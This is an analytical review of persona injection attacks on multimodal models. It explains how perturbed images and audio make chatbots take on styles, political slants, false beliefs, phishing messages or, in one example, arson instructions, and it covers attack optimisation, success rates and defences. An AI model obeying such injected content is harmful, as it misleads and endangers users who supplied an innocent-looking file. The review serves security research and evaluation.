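# Persona injection through images, audio and screenshots in multimodal and computer-use agents

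## How a multimodal model takes in images and sounds, and what a persona is

Persona injection is an attack in which third-party content makes an AI model take on a style, slant or character that its user did not ask for. The content can be an image, a recording or a screenshot, because many language models are now multimodal, meaning they accept images and sounds as well as text. If a user asks such a model about a photograph from the web, a stranger may have chosen the tone, politics or professed identity of the answer. In an early demonstration, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues altered images so that a chatbot talked like a pirate or like Harry Potter (*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, 2023). Researchers have since studied the attack in long conversations, voice assistants and agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots.

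### One sequence for text, images and sound

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes the next token from the sequence of vectors before it. An image has no tokens, so a multimodal model adds a network, called the encoder, that turns the image into vectors the language model can process.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one example, Google's open model Gemma 3. The model's encoder divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector for each. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, about as many as a long paragraph of text would need. A final projection gives these vectors the same width as the ones that represent words.

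Alibaba's Qwen models work in much the same way. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network in Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and text and images can alternate in a sequence of about 250,000 tokens. Each token is represented by a vector called an embedding. In the last step for the older Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

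Audio models represent sound as continuous vectors, as discrete codes, or as both. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency band carries over time. Its encoder then emits one vector for about every 160 milliseconds of sound. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a converter that replaces each fortieth of a second with one of 4,096 numbered codes. A minute of audio becomes 2,400 tokens, which enter the model as one flat sequence, as text does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 audio models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, of which nine used continuous vectors, three used codes and one used both.

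Attackers benefit because they can adjust images and audio more finely than text. Altering text means swapping whole characters or words, which readers tend to notice, while pixel values and waveforms can change in much smaller steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, therefore treat an altered image as a soft prompt, a set of input numbers that match no particular words but steer the model as a written instruction would. Attackers cannot type these numbers into someone else's conversation, but they can search for pixels that the encoder turns into them.

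### What the model receives at each turn

A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it feeds the conversation back in. Write $x$ for the user's messages, $y$ for the model's replies and $\theta$ for the model. In the notation of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the reply at turn $n$ is then

$$y_n = \theta(x_1 \,\|\, y_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, x_{n-1} \,\|\, y_{n-1} \,\|\, x_n)$$

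where the double bar means "followed by". The model's own replies are input again on the next turn. If an attacker gets a sentence into the first reply, that sentence is part of what the model works from when it writes the second.

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) points out that an image from the first message usually stays in the context for the whole chat. The model therefore processes it again long after the user has moved on to other topics, such as holiday plans or the stock market. Computer-use agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes, also process images repeatedly, but they take in new screenshots as they work.

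### Injection and jailbreaking

*Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through images, describes prompt injection as getting a model to mistake data for instructions. In *indirect* prompt injection, the instruction is in material that the model processes and comes from someone who is neither the model's user nor its operator. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the examples of a job candidate's photo in a CV and a picture in a marketing email. Because the victim uploads the file, even a chatbot without internet access is vulnerable.

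In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker. A jailbreaker wants output that the model's safety training forbids, writes the entire input, and does not care whether the reply relates to the picture. A third-party attacker controls only the image or recording, does not know what the user will ask, and needs both the file and the answers to look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues argue that the images from earlier jailbreak research are useless for indirect attacks because the replies wander off topic and a victim would notice.

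Safety training offers limited protection against injection. Chen and colleagues note that a model's response under injection may comply with safety policies and still do damage. For example, a model would not normally refuse to write a rosy account of a falling share price.

### How much a perturbation may change

Visual prompt injection is indirect prompt injection through the images a model receives. An attacker does this either by putting readable words in the image or by applying a perturbation, which is a computed change to the pixels meant to alter the model's behaviour while people notice little. Perturbations also work on audio waveforms. The carrier is the ordinary image or recording that the attacker alters.

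An ordinary image file stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. Image studies usually cap the perturbation $\delta$ with the condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that all the colour values may change at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Schlarmann and Hein set the cap at 8/255, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A cap of 32/255 allows about 12.5%, so the same value can become anything from 88 to 152.

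The cap limits the numerical size of the change but does not guarantee that nobody sees it. The same change is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no cap in their 2023 experiments. For sound, Chen and colleagues report how loud the carrier is relative to the change and how far the spectrum has shifted.

To find a perturbation, attackers choose the output they want and compute how to change each pixel to make that output more likely. They adjust the pixels slightly in that direction, keeping the changes within the cap, and repeat. This calculation requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and black-box if the attacker can only send queries and see the replies.

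Attackers without a model's weights may still be able to rely on transfer, where an attack built on one model works on another. Transfer depends largely on how closely the two models are related. Schlarmann and Hein found that images built to attack an open model also worked on versions that other developers had trained further, but they describe attacks on models available only through a company's remote interface as an open challenge. Chen and colleagues successfully attacked commercial voice agents by making use of the models, or close variants of them, that some providers publish.

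Studies report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reaches its goal, but each study uses its own definition of that goal. Chen and colleagues use two definitions. Under the first, an exact target sentence must appear in the output. Under the second, three language models judge whether the response shows the intended behaviour. Schlarmann and Hein count a success only if the planted recommendation appears in reply to the right question and no related keyword appears in any earlier reply. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable. A modest rate can also understate the danger, since attackers can test many images in private and, as Schlarmann and Hein observe, release only the ones that work.

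### Four degrees of persona

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on language models, reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A chatbot that merely says "aye aye" does not qualify. Attack research uses the term more loosely. Chen and colleagues define "persona control" as altering the model's identity, but their two test targets are promises to talk like a pirate and to respond like a cat.

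It helps to separate four degrees, and to set beside each one a single command that resembles it.

| Degree | As a persona | As a single command |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Every answer comes out in pirate talk | One answer opens with "Ahoy" |
| Slant | The model describes every chart in positive terms | One answer ends with "Buy this share" |
| Claimed identity | The model says it is someone else whenever a user asks | The model signs one email with a false name |
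| Changed conduct | An agent that normally compares prices stops comparing them, whatever the purchase | The agent clicks one particular button |

A persona affects answers to questions that the attacker never foresaw, whereas a command's effect ends with the act it names. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) relies on this difference to test whether personality descriptions affect what agents do. Its prompts describe a temperament, such as quick and intuitive or methodical and thorough, in about 80 words. They avoid directives such as "always read before talking", because seeing an agent carry such a rule from one setting to another would reveal very little.

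Some attacks are borderline. Zhang and colleagues hid several goals in images, including a positive tone and a political bias, which are slants, but also a web address that the model should work into its answers. An address that appears in every answer lasts as long as a slant does, but I would still class it as a single repeated instruction.

### Claiming a name and acting on it

A model can say it is someone else without behaving differently. In June 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues published *Personascope*, a work in progress that measures claimed identity and behavior separately. They used text or training, never images or sounds, to give language models characters such as Voldemort, Stalin and Darth Vader, with Curie as a harmless control.

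The researchers compared four ways of getting OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Voldemort: a system prompt (standing instructions at the top of the conversation), biographical examples placed in the conversation, fine-tuning (further training on examples), and fine-tuning that ties the character to a special tag. The model gave nearly the same answer under all four methods when asked who it was, but its answers differed when asked how a leader can silence critical journalists. It declined to help when given only the examples in the conversation. After fine-tuning without the tag, it suggested finding compromising material on the journalists, and under the system prompt it recommended turning the public against them.

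Berczi and colleagues condensed 11 such measures into two scores between 0 and 1. Persona-adoption depth tracks how fully the model speaks as the character, including when a user asks it to stop playing the role. Value drift tracks how much more harmful its answers to value-laden questions become.

| Method (GPT-4.1 as Voldemort) | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 |
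| Fine-tuning tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

A single answer can make a version's drift look higher or lower than its average. The version with the tag answered the question about journalists with advice on restrictive media laws and criminal charges, yet its average drift is as low as that of the version that declined. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, which could bias the scores, but a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked the methods in the same order. The wording of the questions matters more than the choice of judge. On one item, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the team replaced a leading question with an open one. Most of the other combinations of model, character and method have only eight samples per question.

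Value drift measures only movement towards harm. The models thoroughly adopted the Curie persona but scored near zero because Curie is a cooperative character. A persona that made a shopping assistant favour one brand would probably score near zero too, even though it would change the assistant's behaviour.

The most useful result for judging injected personas is that giving the model only a name in the system prompt changed what it called itself much more than it changed its answers on harmful topics. The prompt "You are Lord Voldemort." produced an adoption depth of 0.85 but a value drift of only 0.18. Four wordings that also told the model to play the part or stay in character produced a value drift between 0.56 and 0.66.

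Thor, a persona that the team did not invent, shows the same gap between the name a model claims and how it behaves. Models at the UK's AI Security Institute had adopted this persona, a self-described AI that "exposes threats to the AI community", during a study of misaligned behaviour. When Berczi and colleagues brought it back, the model named itself Thor in all eight samples but refused all 40 openly harmful requests. An image or recording that gets a model to claim a new name may likewise leave its choices mostly unchanged, but an experiment with text can't establish that.

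## The 2023 experiments that made a chatbot talk like a pirate

The idea of planting a character through a picture goes back to a short paper that Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Cornell Tech released in July 2023. They combined two older lines of research, adversarial examples and indirect prompt injection. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make mistakes. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) traces them to 2013, when researchers found that pixel changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier name the wrong object. Greshake and colleagues had introduced indirect prompt injection for text earlier in 2023.

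Other groups were altering images for jailbreaks at about the same time. In one experiment that Mozes and colleagues describe, MiniGPT-4, an open model with 13 billion parameters, handled harmful requests appropriately when they came with ordinary pictures but produced harmful text when they came with altered ones. The user was the attacker in that experiment but the victim in the Cornell team's work. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a paper on extracting private data through images, still credits the team for this, citing its work as the multimodal counterpart of Greshake's attack.

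### A harmless user with a stranger's file

The threat model assumes that the user is benign and wants to know something about an image or a sound clip, and that nobody has tampered with the chatbot before the conversation. The attacker makes the file and lures the user into asking about it, but can't see or control anything the user writes before or after that question.

In the attacks that Greshake and colleagues described, the model itself fetches the hostile text, for example when it summarises a web page. In these experiments the user supplies the file, so isolating the model does not help. Besides the job applications and marketing emails mentioned earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues list WhatsApp voice messages, advertising banners and clickjacking, which tricks people into clicking on something other than what they intended.

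Some routes don't require an upload. Ben Nassi, one of the four, presented the work at the Black Hat Europe security conference in December 2023. His slides, *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds* (Nassi, 2023), describe a browser's built-in assistant that interprets a picture on a page and an email program that interprets a picture in a message. They also describe a use with no victim, in which someone hides secret text in an image to get it past a censor and the recipient recovers the text by asking a chatbot about the image.

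The team assumed white-box access, arguing that companies release capable models openly and that closed models may leak. The first argument is stronger because, as Nassi points out, many companies build products on open models. But his slides list as a limitation that each model needs a separate perturbation. An attacker who posts a picture on a public page therefore has to guess which chatbot its visitors use.

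The model must also keep answering sensibly about the original picture or sound, whereas classical adversarial examples are designed to change a model's behaviour completely.

### Two simpler routes that failed

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. LLaVA accepts images and text. Its image encoder is CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and a single matrix converts CLIP's output into vectors for the language model. PandaGPT also accepts sound and uses ImageBind, an encoder from Meta that handles six kinds of input. Both models generate text with Vicuna, a chatbot made by further training Meta's LLaMA.

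Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried writing the instruction into the picture or adding a spoken version to the recording. Neither LLaVA nor PandaGPT followed it. The researchers noted that the method might still work on models trained to read text in images or obey voice commands, and for images they were soon proved right. Zhang and colleagues point to examples, collected by the programmer Simon Willison in October 2023, in which pixels spell out a prompt in a shade that people can't tell from the background. The method's failure on two early models is therefore weak evidence about the safety of models that read well.

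The second idea was to bypass reading altogether. If the attacker could find an image whose vectors were the same as those of a written instruction, the model would process the image as if it were that instruction. In the paper's notation, $\phi_{enc}^{I}$ is the image encoder, $\theta_{emb}^{T}$ is the part of the language model that turns text into vectors, $x^{T,w}$ is the instruction $w$ as text, and $x^{I,w}$ is the image the attacker is looking for:

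$$\phi_{enc}^{I}(x^{I,w}) = \theta_{emb}^{T}(x^{T,w})$$

The team gives three reasons why this fails. One is the modality gap, the tendency of vectors from different kinds of input to lie in different regions. CLIP's designers trained it to place a picture's vector near its caption's, but the caption's vector comes from CLIP's own text network. Vicuna's word vectors come from another model, and nobody had trained the two to produce similar vectors. The researchers say no image or sound gives vectors close to those of a text prompt.

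Another obstacle is that ImageBind condenses a whole picture or recording into one vector, as large as the vector LLaMA uses for a single token. An instruction of a dozen words needs at least a dozen such vectors, so the two sides of the equation have different shapes.

The last reason would apply even if the match succeeded. An image with the vectors of a written instruction would no longer have the vectors of a photograph, so the model could not answer questions about the picture, and the user would notice at once.

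### Making the model state the instruction

In the approach that worked, the attacker picks a target text and searches for a perturbation that makes the model output it, as described in the previous section. The search doesn't constrain the vectors in between. Because the model writes one token at a time, the search scores each target token assuming the earlier ones are already in place. The attacker doesn't know how the user will phrase the question, so they use plausible questions instead.

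A search like this can only target a fixed text. That is enough for what the team calls a targeted-output attack, in which the chatbot's first reply is, for example, a message sending the user to a malicious website. But it can't make the chatbot play a pirate, because what a pirate should say depends on the user's question, which the attacker will never see.

Dialogue poisoning avoids the problem because the perturbation only has to make the model produce one fixed sentence, stating the attacker's instruction, in its first reply. It doesn't have to control the later replies, because the first reply is included in the input on every later turn, which keeps the instruction in the conversation as plain text. The pirate dialogue with LLaVA illustrates this.

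In the first turn, the user uploads the altered picture, $x^{I*}$, and types "Can you describe this image?" ($x_1^T$). The perturbation leads the model to reply with the attacker's sentence, so $y_1 = w$, in which the model says it will follow an instruction to talk like a pirate.

**Second turn.** The user asks a further question, $x_2^T$. The software puts together the history $h$, which consists of the first message and the first reply, and adds the new question. The model computes

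$$y_2 = \theta(h \,\|\, x_2^T) = \theta(x_1^T \,\|\, x^{I*} \,\|\, w \,\|\, x_2^T)$$

The model works normally in this step. It has a picture, a statement of how it will talk and a question, and it answers the question in pirate talk. It can still find an object the user asks about, because the perturbation has not destroyed the picture's content.

**Third turn.** The history has grown by one question and one answer:

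$$y_3 = \theta(x_1^T \,\|\, x^{I*} \,\|\, w \,\|\, x_2^T \,\|\, y_2 \,\|\, x_3^T)$$

After the first turn, the context contains the altered picture, the planted sentence and a reply in pirate talk. The reply probably strengthens the effect, since language models tend to continue patterns in their context. The team did not test these influences separately, for example by restoring the original picture after the first turn, so their dialogues do not show how much of the persona comes from the sentence alone.

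The sentence influences the chatbot as long as it stays in the conversation history. Nassi describes chatbots as taking the last $k$ responses into account. If so, the sentence drops out after $k$ further replies, though the pirate replies that followed it would remain for a while. The researchers also did not test whether those replies alone would keep the chatbot in character.

The researchers considered two ways of wording the model's first reply. In one, the model gives a generic answer, then outputs the marker that opens a user's turn, and then the instruction. On the next turn, the instruction looks like a request from the user. But chat software may filter such markers out of a model's replies, so the researchers preferred the other wording, in which the model appears to have decided by itself to follow the instruction.

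The perturbation therefore produces only a sentence, and the persona comes from the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that the attack is limited by how well the model follows instructions and keeps track of the conversation, not by the injection method. They expected more capable models to be susceptible to more sophisticated instructions, but they ran no experiment on a larger model to support this.

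### Characters from images, phishing and Italy from sound

The paper shows seven attacks. In every one, the user opens by asking the model to describe the image or the sound.

| Medium | Model | What the attacker planted | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | LLaVA | Talk like a pirate | Dialogue poisoning |
| Image | LLaVA | Talk like Harry Potter | Dialogue poisoning |
| Image | LLaVA | Mention the word "cow" | Dialogue poisoning |
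| Image | LLaVA | Tell the user how to burn down the house | Dialogue poisoning |
| Image | PandaGPT | A phishing message | Targeted output |
| Sound | PandaGPT | A phishing message | Targeted output |
| Sound | PandaGPT | Mention Italy in responses | Dialogue poisoning |

The team altered the whole picture in the pirate example. In the Harry Potter example, they changed only part of it, in a fairly unimportant area, and the change looks like an image-processing fault. Nassi calls this variant a sticker because it changes only a few rows of pixels. The cow example, also a partial change, showed that LLaVA could still analyse the picture while obeying the instruction.

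The arson example used a well-known, reputedly cursed picture of a crying boy. The researchers printed the dialogue about the altered picture beside one about the original, so readers can see that the dangerous turn came from the perturbation. They did the same for the Italy recording. These comparisons are the closest the paper comes to a control, but one conversation per version is too few to measure the difference.

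On the previous section's scale, talking like a pirate or Harry Potter is a style. Neither example tests whether the model would insist on its new identity when questioned, let alone make different choices. Mentioning Italy in every answer is a single repeated instruction, like the web address that Zhang and colleagues planted.

Both characters in the paper come from images, not sound. Summaries of the work can easily give a different impression. For example, the abstract of the Black Hat talk, in Thinkst's *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds*, says "dedicated images and audio samples" made the two models answer like a pirate and like Harry Potter, without separating the two media.

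Both also come from LLaVA, which cannot process sound. PandaGPT can, but the team published no character for it in images or sound. Sound might have worked just as well, since the search for a perturbation is essentially the same for a waveform, and the Italy recording shows that an instruction planted by sound can last beyond the first reply. Larger-scale tests of identity changes through audio came only in 2026, with Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack.

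### What seven dialogues can establish

These are historical results from two small models that have long been outdated. Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented them as first proofs of concept, made with very limited computing resources (a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory). Cost would therefore not have kept many people from trying the attack.

The largest gap is the lack of a success rate. The team showed seven attacks that worked but did not report how many others failed. The models' word choice is also partly random, and the team warned that repeating the experiments might produce different dialogues. Zhang and colleagues, whose follow-up shares two authors with the original, describe it as "several examples, without systematic evaluation". Work on such weaknesses often circulated before peer review at the time. Of the 15 papers that Mozes and colleagues cite in their chapter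 on vulnerabilities, only three had passed peer review.

The researchers answered that even an attack that sometimes fails is a meaningful risk once people use the models for real tasks. This is convincing for phishing, since an attacker can send the same picture to thousands of people and needs only a few to fall for it. It is less convincing for a persona that has to last through a conversation, because the danger also depends on how many turns the effect lasts, which the team did not count. Schlarmann and Hein later designed an attack specifically for long conversations and measured its success.

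The experiments also leave open how well the attack would work on real victims. The published dialogues all begin with the same kind of question, and the paper gives no results for users who open with something else, such as a request to translate a sign in the photo. The perturbation's size was also not limited, and Nassi acknowledged that people might see it and that compressing the image or the recording might break the attack. Many messaging services and websites compress the files people send through them.

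Finally, the user can read the attacker's instruction. Someone who asks for a description of a picture and gets a declaration about talking like a pirate has good reason to be suspicious. The researchers conceded that this makes dialogue poisoning not stealthy. They suggested paraphrasing the instruction so that it stands out less, provided the model can still follow it, but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues instead dropped the declaration and used the picture itself as a soft prompt, which let them change the tone of an answer without any instruction appearing in it.

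## Images that set the tone of every answer

Dialogue poisoning leaves the attacker's sentence in the chatbot's first reply, where the user can read it. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Cornell Tech, posted a method that needs no such sentence, then presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They call the images "self-interpreting images" and the hidden command in each one a "meta-instruction".

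Their paper opens with a chart of a falling share price. A user asked LLaVA how the fall might affect investor confidence. When shown the unaltered chart, LLaVA answered that the fall could harm confidence. When shown a chart altered to produce a positive spin, it answered that the fall could be an opportunity to buy at a lower price. Both answers are about the chart, and neither contains anything that looks like an instruction.

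### Fitting a picture to slanted answers

Soft prompts began as an efficient way to adapt a language model to a task. Developers leave the model's weights alone and adjust only some of its input vectors until the output is what they want. An attacker adjusts the pixels of an image in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues require two things of every answer. Write $p$ for the user's question, $x$ for the original picture, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $\theta$ for the model and $z$ for the property the attacker wants, such as a positive tone. The attack succeeds if

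$$\alpha(\theta(p, x+\delta),\, z) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(p,\, x,\, \theta(p, x+\delta)) = 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 when the answer has property $z$, and $\beta$ is 1 when it is a suitable reply to the question about the picture. Jailbreak images are designed to meet only the first condition.

To meet both, the researchers collected example answers that were already relevant and slanted. They gave ChatGPT a picture with a label and had it write questions about the labelled object. Then they had ChatGPT answer each question with the desired slant. If fewer than 80% of the answers passed an automatic check for the slant, they generated the answers again. Finally, they searched for a single perturbation that made the target model likely to give these answers. In simplified notation, with $y_i$ as the slanted answer to question $p_i$, the search is

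$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(p_i, x+\delta),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The penalty $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model assigns the wanted answer a low probability. A perturbation that forced one fixed sentence would incur a large penalty, since no single sentence suits dozens of different questions. The search therefore favours perturbations that reproduce the subject and slant the example answers share. Fitting one image took 1 to 3.5 hours on one or two graphics cards.

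The paper uses a diagram of its method to illustrate the difference from a fixed sentence. An image fitted to a single string made LLaVA reply "Yes, this is an excellent paper!" whether the user asked if the paper was good or what a meta-instruction was. An image fitted to negative answers made it criticise the paper in reply to the first question and mock the concept in reply to the second.

### Copying the effect of a written prompt

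Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, had already optimized each image on many questions at once. In one experiment they wanted LLaVA to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Example answers convey this false claim poorly, because most questions, such as what the capital of the United States is, have the same answer wherever the tower stands.

Their solution, prompt matching, uses the model's behaviour as the target. The researchers placed a written instruction about the tower before each of tens of thousands of ordinary text requests. For each request, they recorded the scores LLaVA gave to every possible next token, as well as the token it chose. They then fitted an image that produced the same scores without the written instruction. The instruction affects the scores even where the wording of the answer stays the same.

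The false belief also affected LLaVA's answers to related questions. LLaVA repeated the instruction's claim that the tower was next to the Colosseum, and it added that the river beside the tower was the Tiber, which the instruction had not mentioned. Bailey and colleagues graded the answers to 20 such questions by hand. The written instruction worked on all of them. An image with an uncapped perturbation worked on 85%, one capped at 64/255 on 70%, one at 32/255 on 40% and one at 8/255 on 5%.

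Forcing one exact sentence was far easier than planting the belief about the tower. With a cap of only 4/255, forcing the sentence succeeded in 94% of trials, while planting the belief did not work at all. A persona is more like the belief, because it also has to show up in answers to questions the attacker never saw. High success rates for planted sentences are therefore weak evidence about planted personas.

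Prompt matching copies the model's response to a written prompt, so it can do no better than that prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead took their target answers from ChatGPT, a stronger model than the ones they attacked, so an image could in principle do better than a written request. They also fitted each image to questions about the picture, whereas Bailey and colleagues used general text requests, so their search did not reward preserving answers about the picture.

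*Image Hijacks*, by Bailey and colleagues, defines a more general technique, behaviour matching, which covers anything that a set of example answers can describe. One of the paper's images made LLaVA copy the user's own message into a command to send an email, with a success rate of 96% at a perturbation limit of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues describe behaviour matching too narrowly, as a way to output predefined strings. Under the original definition, self-interpreting images are a special case of behaviour matching, and what is new about them is the choice of examples.

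### Twelve objectives on three models

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 photographs from two standard research collections, with 100 questions for each. They used 40 questions per photograph to fit the image and the other 60 to test it, giving 900 test questions per objective. The twelve objectives were a positive, negative or neutral tone, formal or informal language, answers in English, French or Spanish, a Republican or Democratic bias, an advertisement for an investment scheme, and a web address.

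The targets were MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both built on Vicuna 13B, and LLaVA, built on Llama 2 13B. Each pixel could change by at most 32/255, four times the limit Schlarmann and Hein later used.

Automatic classifiers judged tone, formality and language, while ChatGPT judged political bias and advertising. The researchers compared the altered images with the original picture and question alone, and with the same picture and question plus a written request for the slant. A real attacker could not add that request because the user writes the prompt. Each cell below gives the share of answers that met the objective with no attack, with the written request and with the altered image, in that order.

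| Objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.18 / 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.43 |
| Negative tone | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.02 / 0.18 |
| Spanish | 0.00 / 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.37 |
| Informal language | 0.01 / 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.99 / 0.21 |
| Republican bias | 0.00 / 0.22 / 0.45 | 0.00 / 0.27 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.13 / 0.27 |
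| Democratic bias | 0.00 / 0.15 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.37 |
| Advertisement | 0.00 / 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.49 |

LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when the prompt asked it to, but it answered in Spanish for 21% of questions about the altered images. All three models advertised the investment scheme more often when shown an altered image than when asked to in writing.

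The images did not always work. Images meant to make LLaVA negative produced negative answers 5% of the time, compared with 3% with no attack and 25% with a written request. On InstructBLIP, images with the same objective made negative answers rarer than they were with the original pictures. LLaVA also adopted each political bias less often from an image than from a written request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all twelve meta-instructions achieve results comparable to written ones, but this overstates the evidence. The table leaves out English, formal language and neutral tone. Success on these objectives shows little, because the models already used English and formal language in at least 94% of answers and their tone was usually neutral. The written request is also a poor baseline for InstructBLIP. When the prompt asked for formal language, the share of formal answers fell from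 94% to 13%. Written requests about style seem to have made this model's answers informal whatever they asked for, so the 99% for informal language probably doesn't show that it followed the instruction.

The images also did not set the tone of every answer, so they fell well short of giving the models a consistent character. No image type succeeded on more than 51% of questions, except for French and Spanish on MiniGPT-4 and the objectives that the models met anyway. A user who asked MiniGPT-4 five questions about a picture altered for positive tone would get about two positive answers, one of which would probably have been positive without the alteration.

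The paper claims that the user's entire conversation will follow the meta-instruction, but its scores are for separate questions. It does include examples with follow-up questions. In one, a user asks LLaVA about the colour of an apple. When the image is altered for Democratic bias, the model goes on to connect the red with the redistribution of wealth, and with the Republican version it mentions the blood of Americans who died for freedom.

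Larger perturbations influence the answers more but are easier to see. On MiniGPT-4, halving the cap on the change to each pixel value to 16/255 reduced positive answers from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for the original pictures in the main results. The researchers also tried capping the total change across the picture instead, so that some pixels could change a lot if others changed little. The loosest cap of this kind gave 83% positive answers, more than the written request did, while the tightest gave 25%.

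### Answers that stay on the subject

To check the second condition, $\beta$, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each answer was relevant to the question and the picture. On average, it judged about 96% of the answers relevant, compared with zero for images made with an earlier jailbreak method under the same cap.

This result also resolves a concern about the main table, which scores slant without checking whether the answers are relevant. If 44% of MiniGPT-4's answers were positive and no more than about 4% were off the subject, then at least about 40% were both positive and on the subject.

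The similarity scores are less reassuring. The researchers compared the encoder's vectors for original and altered pictures, where a higher number means a closer match. For MiniGPT-4, the average was 0.580, compared with 0.685 for ordinary edits such as blurring or flipping and 0.535 for two unrelated pictures. The altered pictures therefore scored closer to unrelated pictures than to edited ones. InstructBLIP showed the same pattern, but LLaVA did not. The perturbation evidently changes much of what the encoder passes on, even if enough remains for a sensible answer.

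Zhang and colleagues did not test people, and they leave to later studies whether users find the slanted answers plausible or change their minds because of them.

### Harry Potter at the lake

In the example closest to a persona, a user showed MiniGPT-4 a photograph of a pier on a mountain lake and asked about the peak seasons for visiting. When the prompt also asked it to talk like Harry Potter, the model declined, saying that as an AI language model it could not mimic how particular people speak. When the photograph was altered to produce that style and the prompt did not mention it, the model described the summer crowds at "Hogwarts lake" and recommended a website on the subject. Other altered versions of the photograph produced an answer in pirate talk and one meant to sound like Hemingway, which mentioned mist, mountains and an unblemished lily.

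The paper offers the Harry Potter image as an illustration and doesn't report how often it worked. None of the twelve scored objectives was to play a character, because the researchers chose properties that software could check. The introduction attributes the example to LLaVA, but the figure names MiniGPT-4.

The model moves the lake into Harry Potter's world, which makes the answer false as a description of the photograph. It never claims to be Harry Potter and does not talk much like him. The pirate answer is a better example of a planted style because it gives the months to visit and changes only the manner of speaking.

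An image can succeed where a written request fails. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this happens because training on picture descriptions suppressed some of the language model's ability to follow instructions, and the image restores it by acting as a soft prompt.

Some evidence supports this. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna as their language model, yet a written request for Spanish worked 79% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and 1% on InstructBLIP. Vicuna can evidently answer in Spanish, so something InstructBLIP's developers added must interfere with this. *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (2024) documents a similar loss in LLaVA-style models. Across 7,740 tasks in fourteen languages, adding an image to the question lowered the probability of a reply in the right language by 6% to 53%.

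But the comparison between image and request is unequal, because the researchers fitted each image to dozens of example answers, while the written request was a single unoptimised sentence. An image fitted to Spanish answers may make Spanish words more likely without restoring any general ability to follow instructions, and the scores look the same in either case.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

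- Give the underlying language model a text description of the picture and the same written request. If Llama 2 then answers in Spanish while LLaVA does not, LLaVA's visual training is the likely cause. The Harry Potter refusal needs this test most, because it reads like a stock chatbot refusal that Vicuna might give without any picture.
- Repair the model and repeat the comparison. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) reduced the bias towards English by adding text in several languages to the training data, and also explored merging the visually trained model with the original language model. If the conjecture is right, written requests should catch up with images on a model repaired in this way.
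- Optimise the written request as well. Bailey and colleagues did this for other goals, using a string of 32 tokens, as many as an image takes up in LLaVA. The string produced an exact target sentence in 13.5% of trials, against 100% for the best images, but it came much closer on jailbreaks, with 82% against 92%. If an optimised string made LLaVA answer in Spanish as often as an image does, the advantage would come from the optimisation and not from the image.

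### Compression, noise and anomaly checks

A company that runs a chatbot can process each picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and a small perturbation consists largely of such detail. Zhang and colleagues tested compression on MiniGPT-4, along with adding random noise and DiffPure, which adds noise and then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version.

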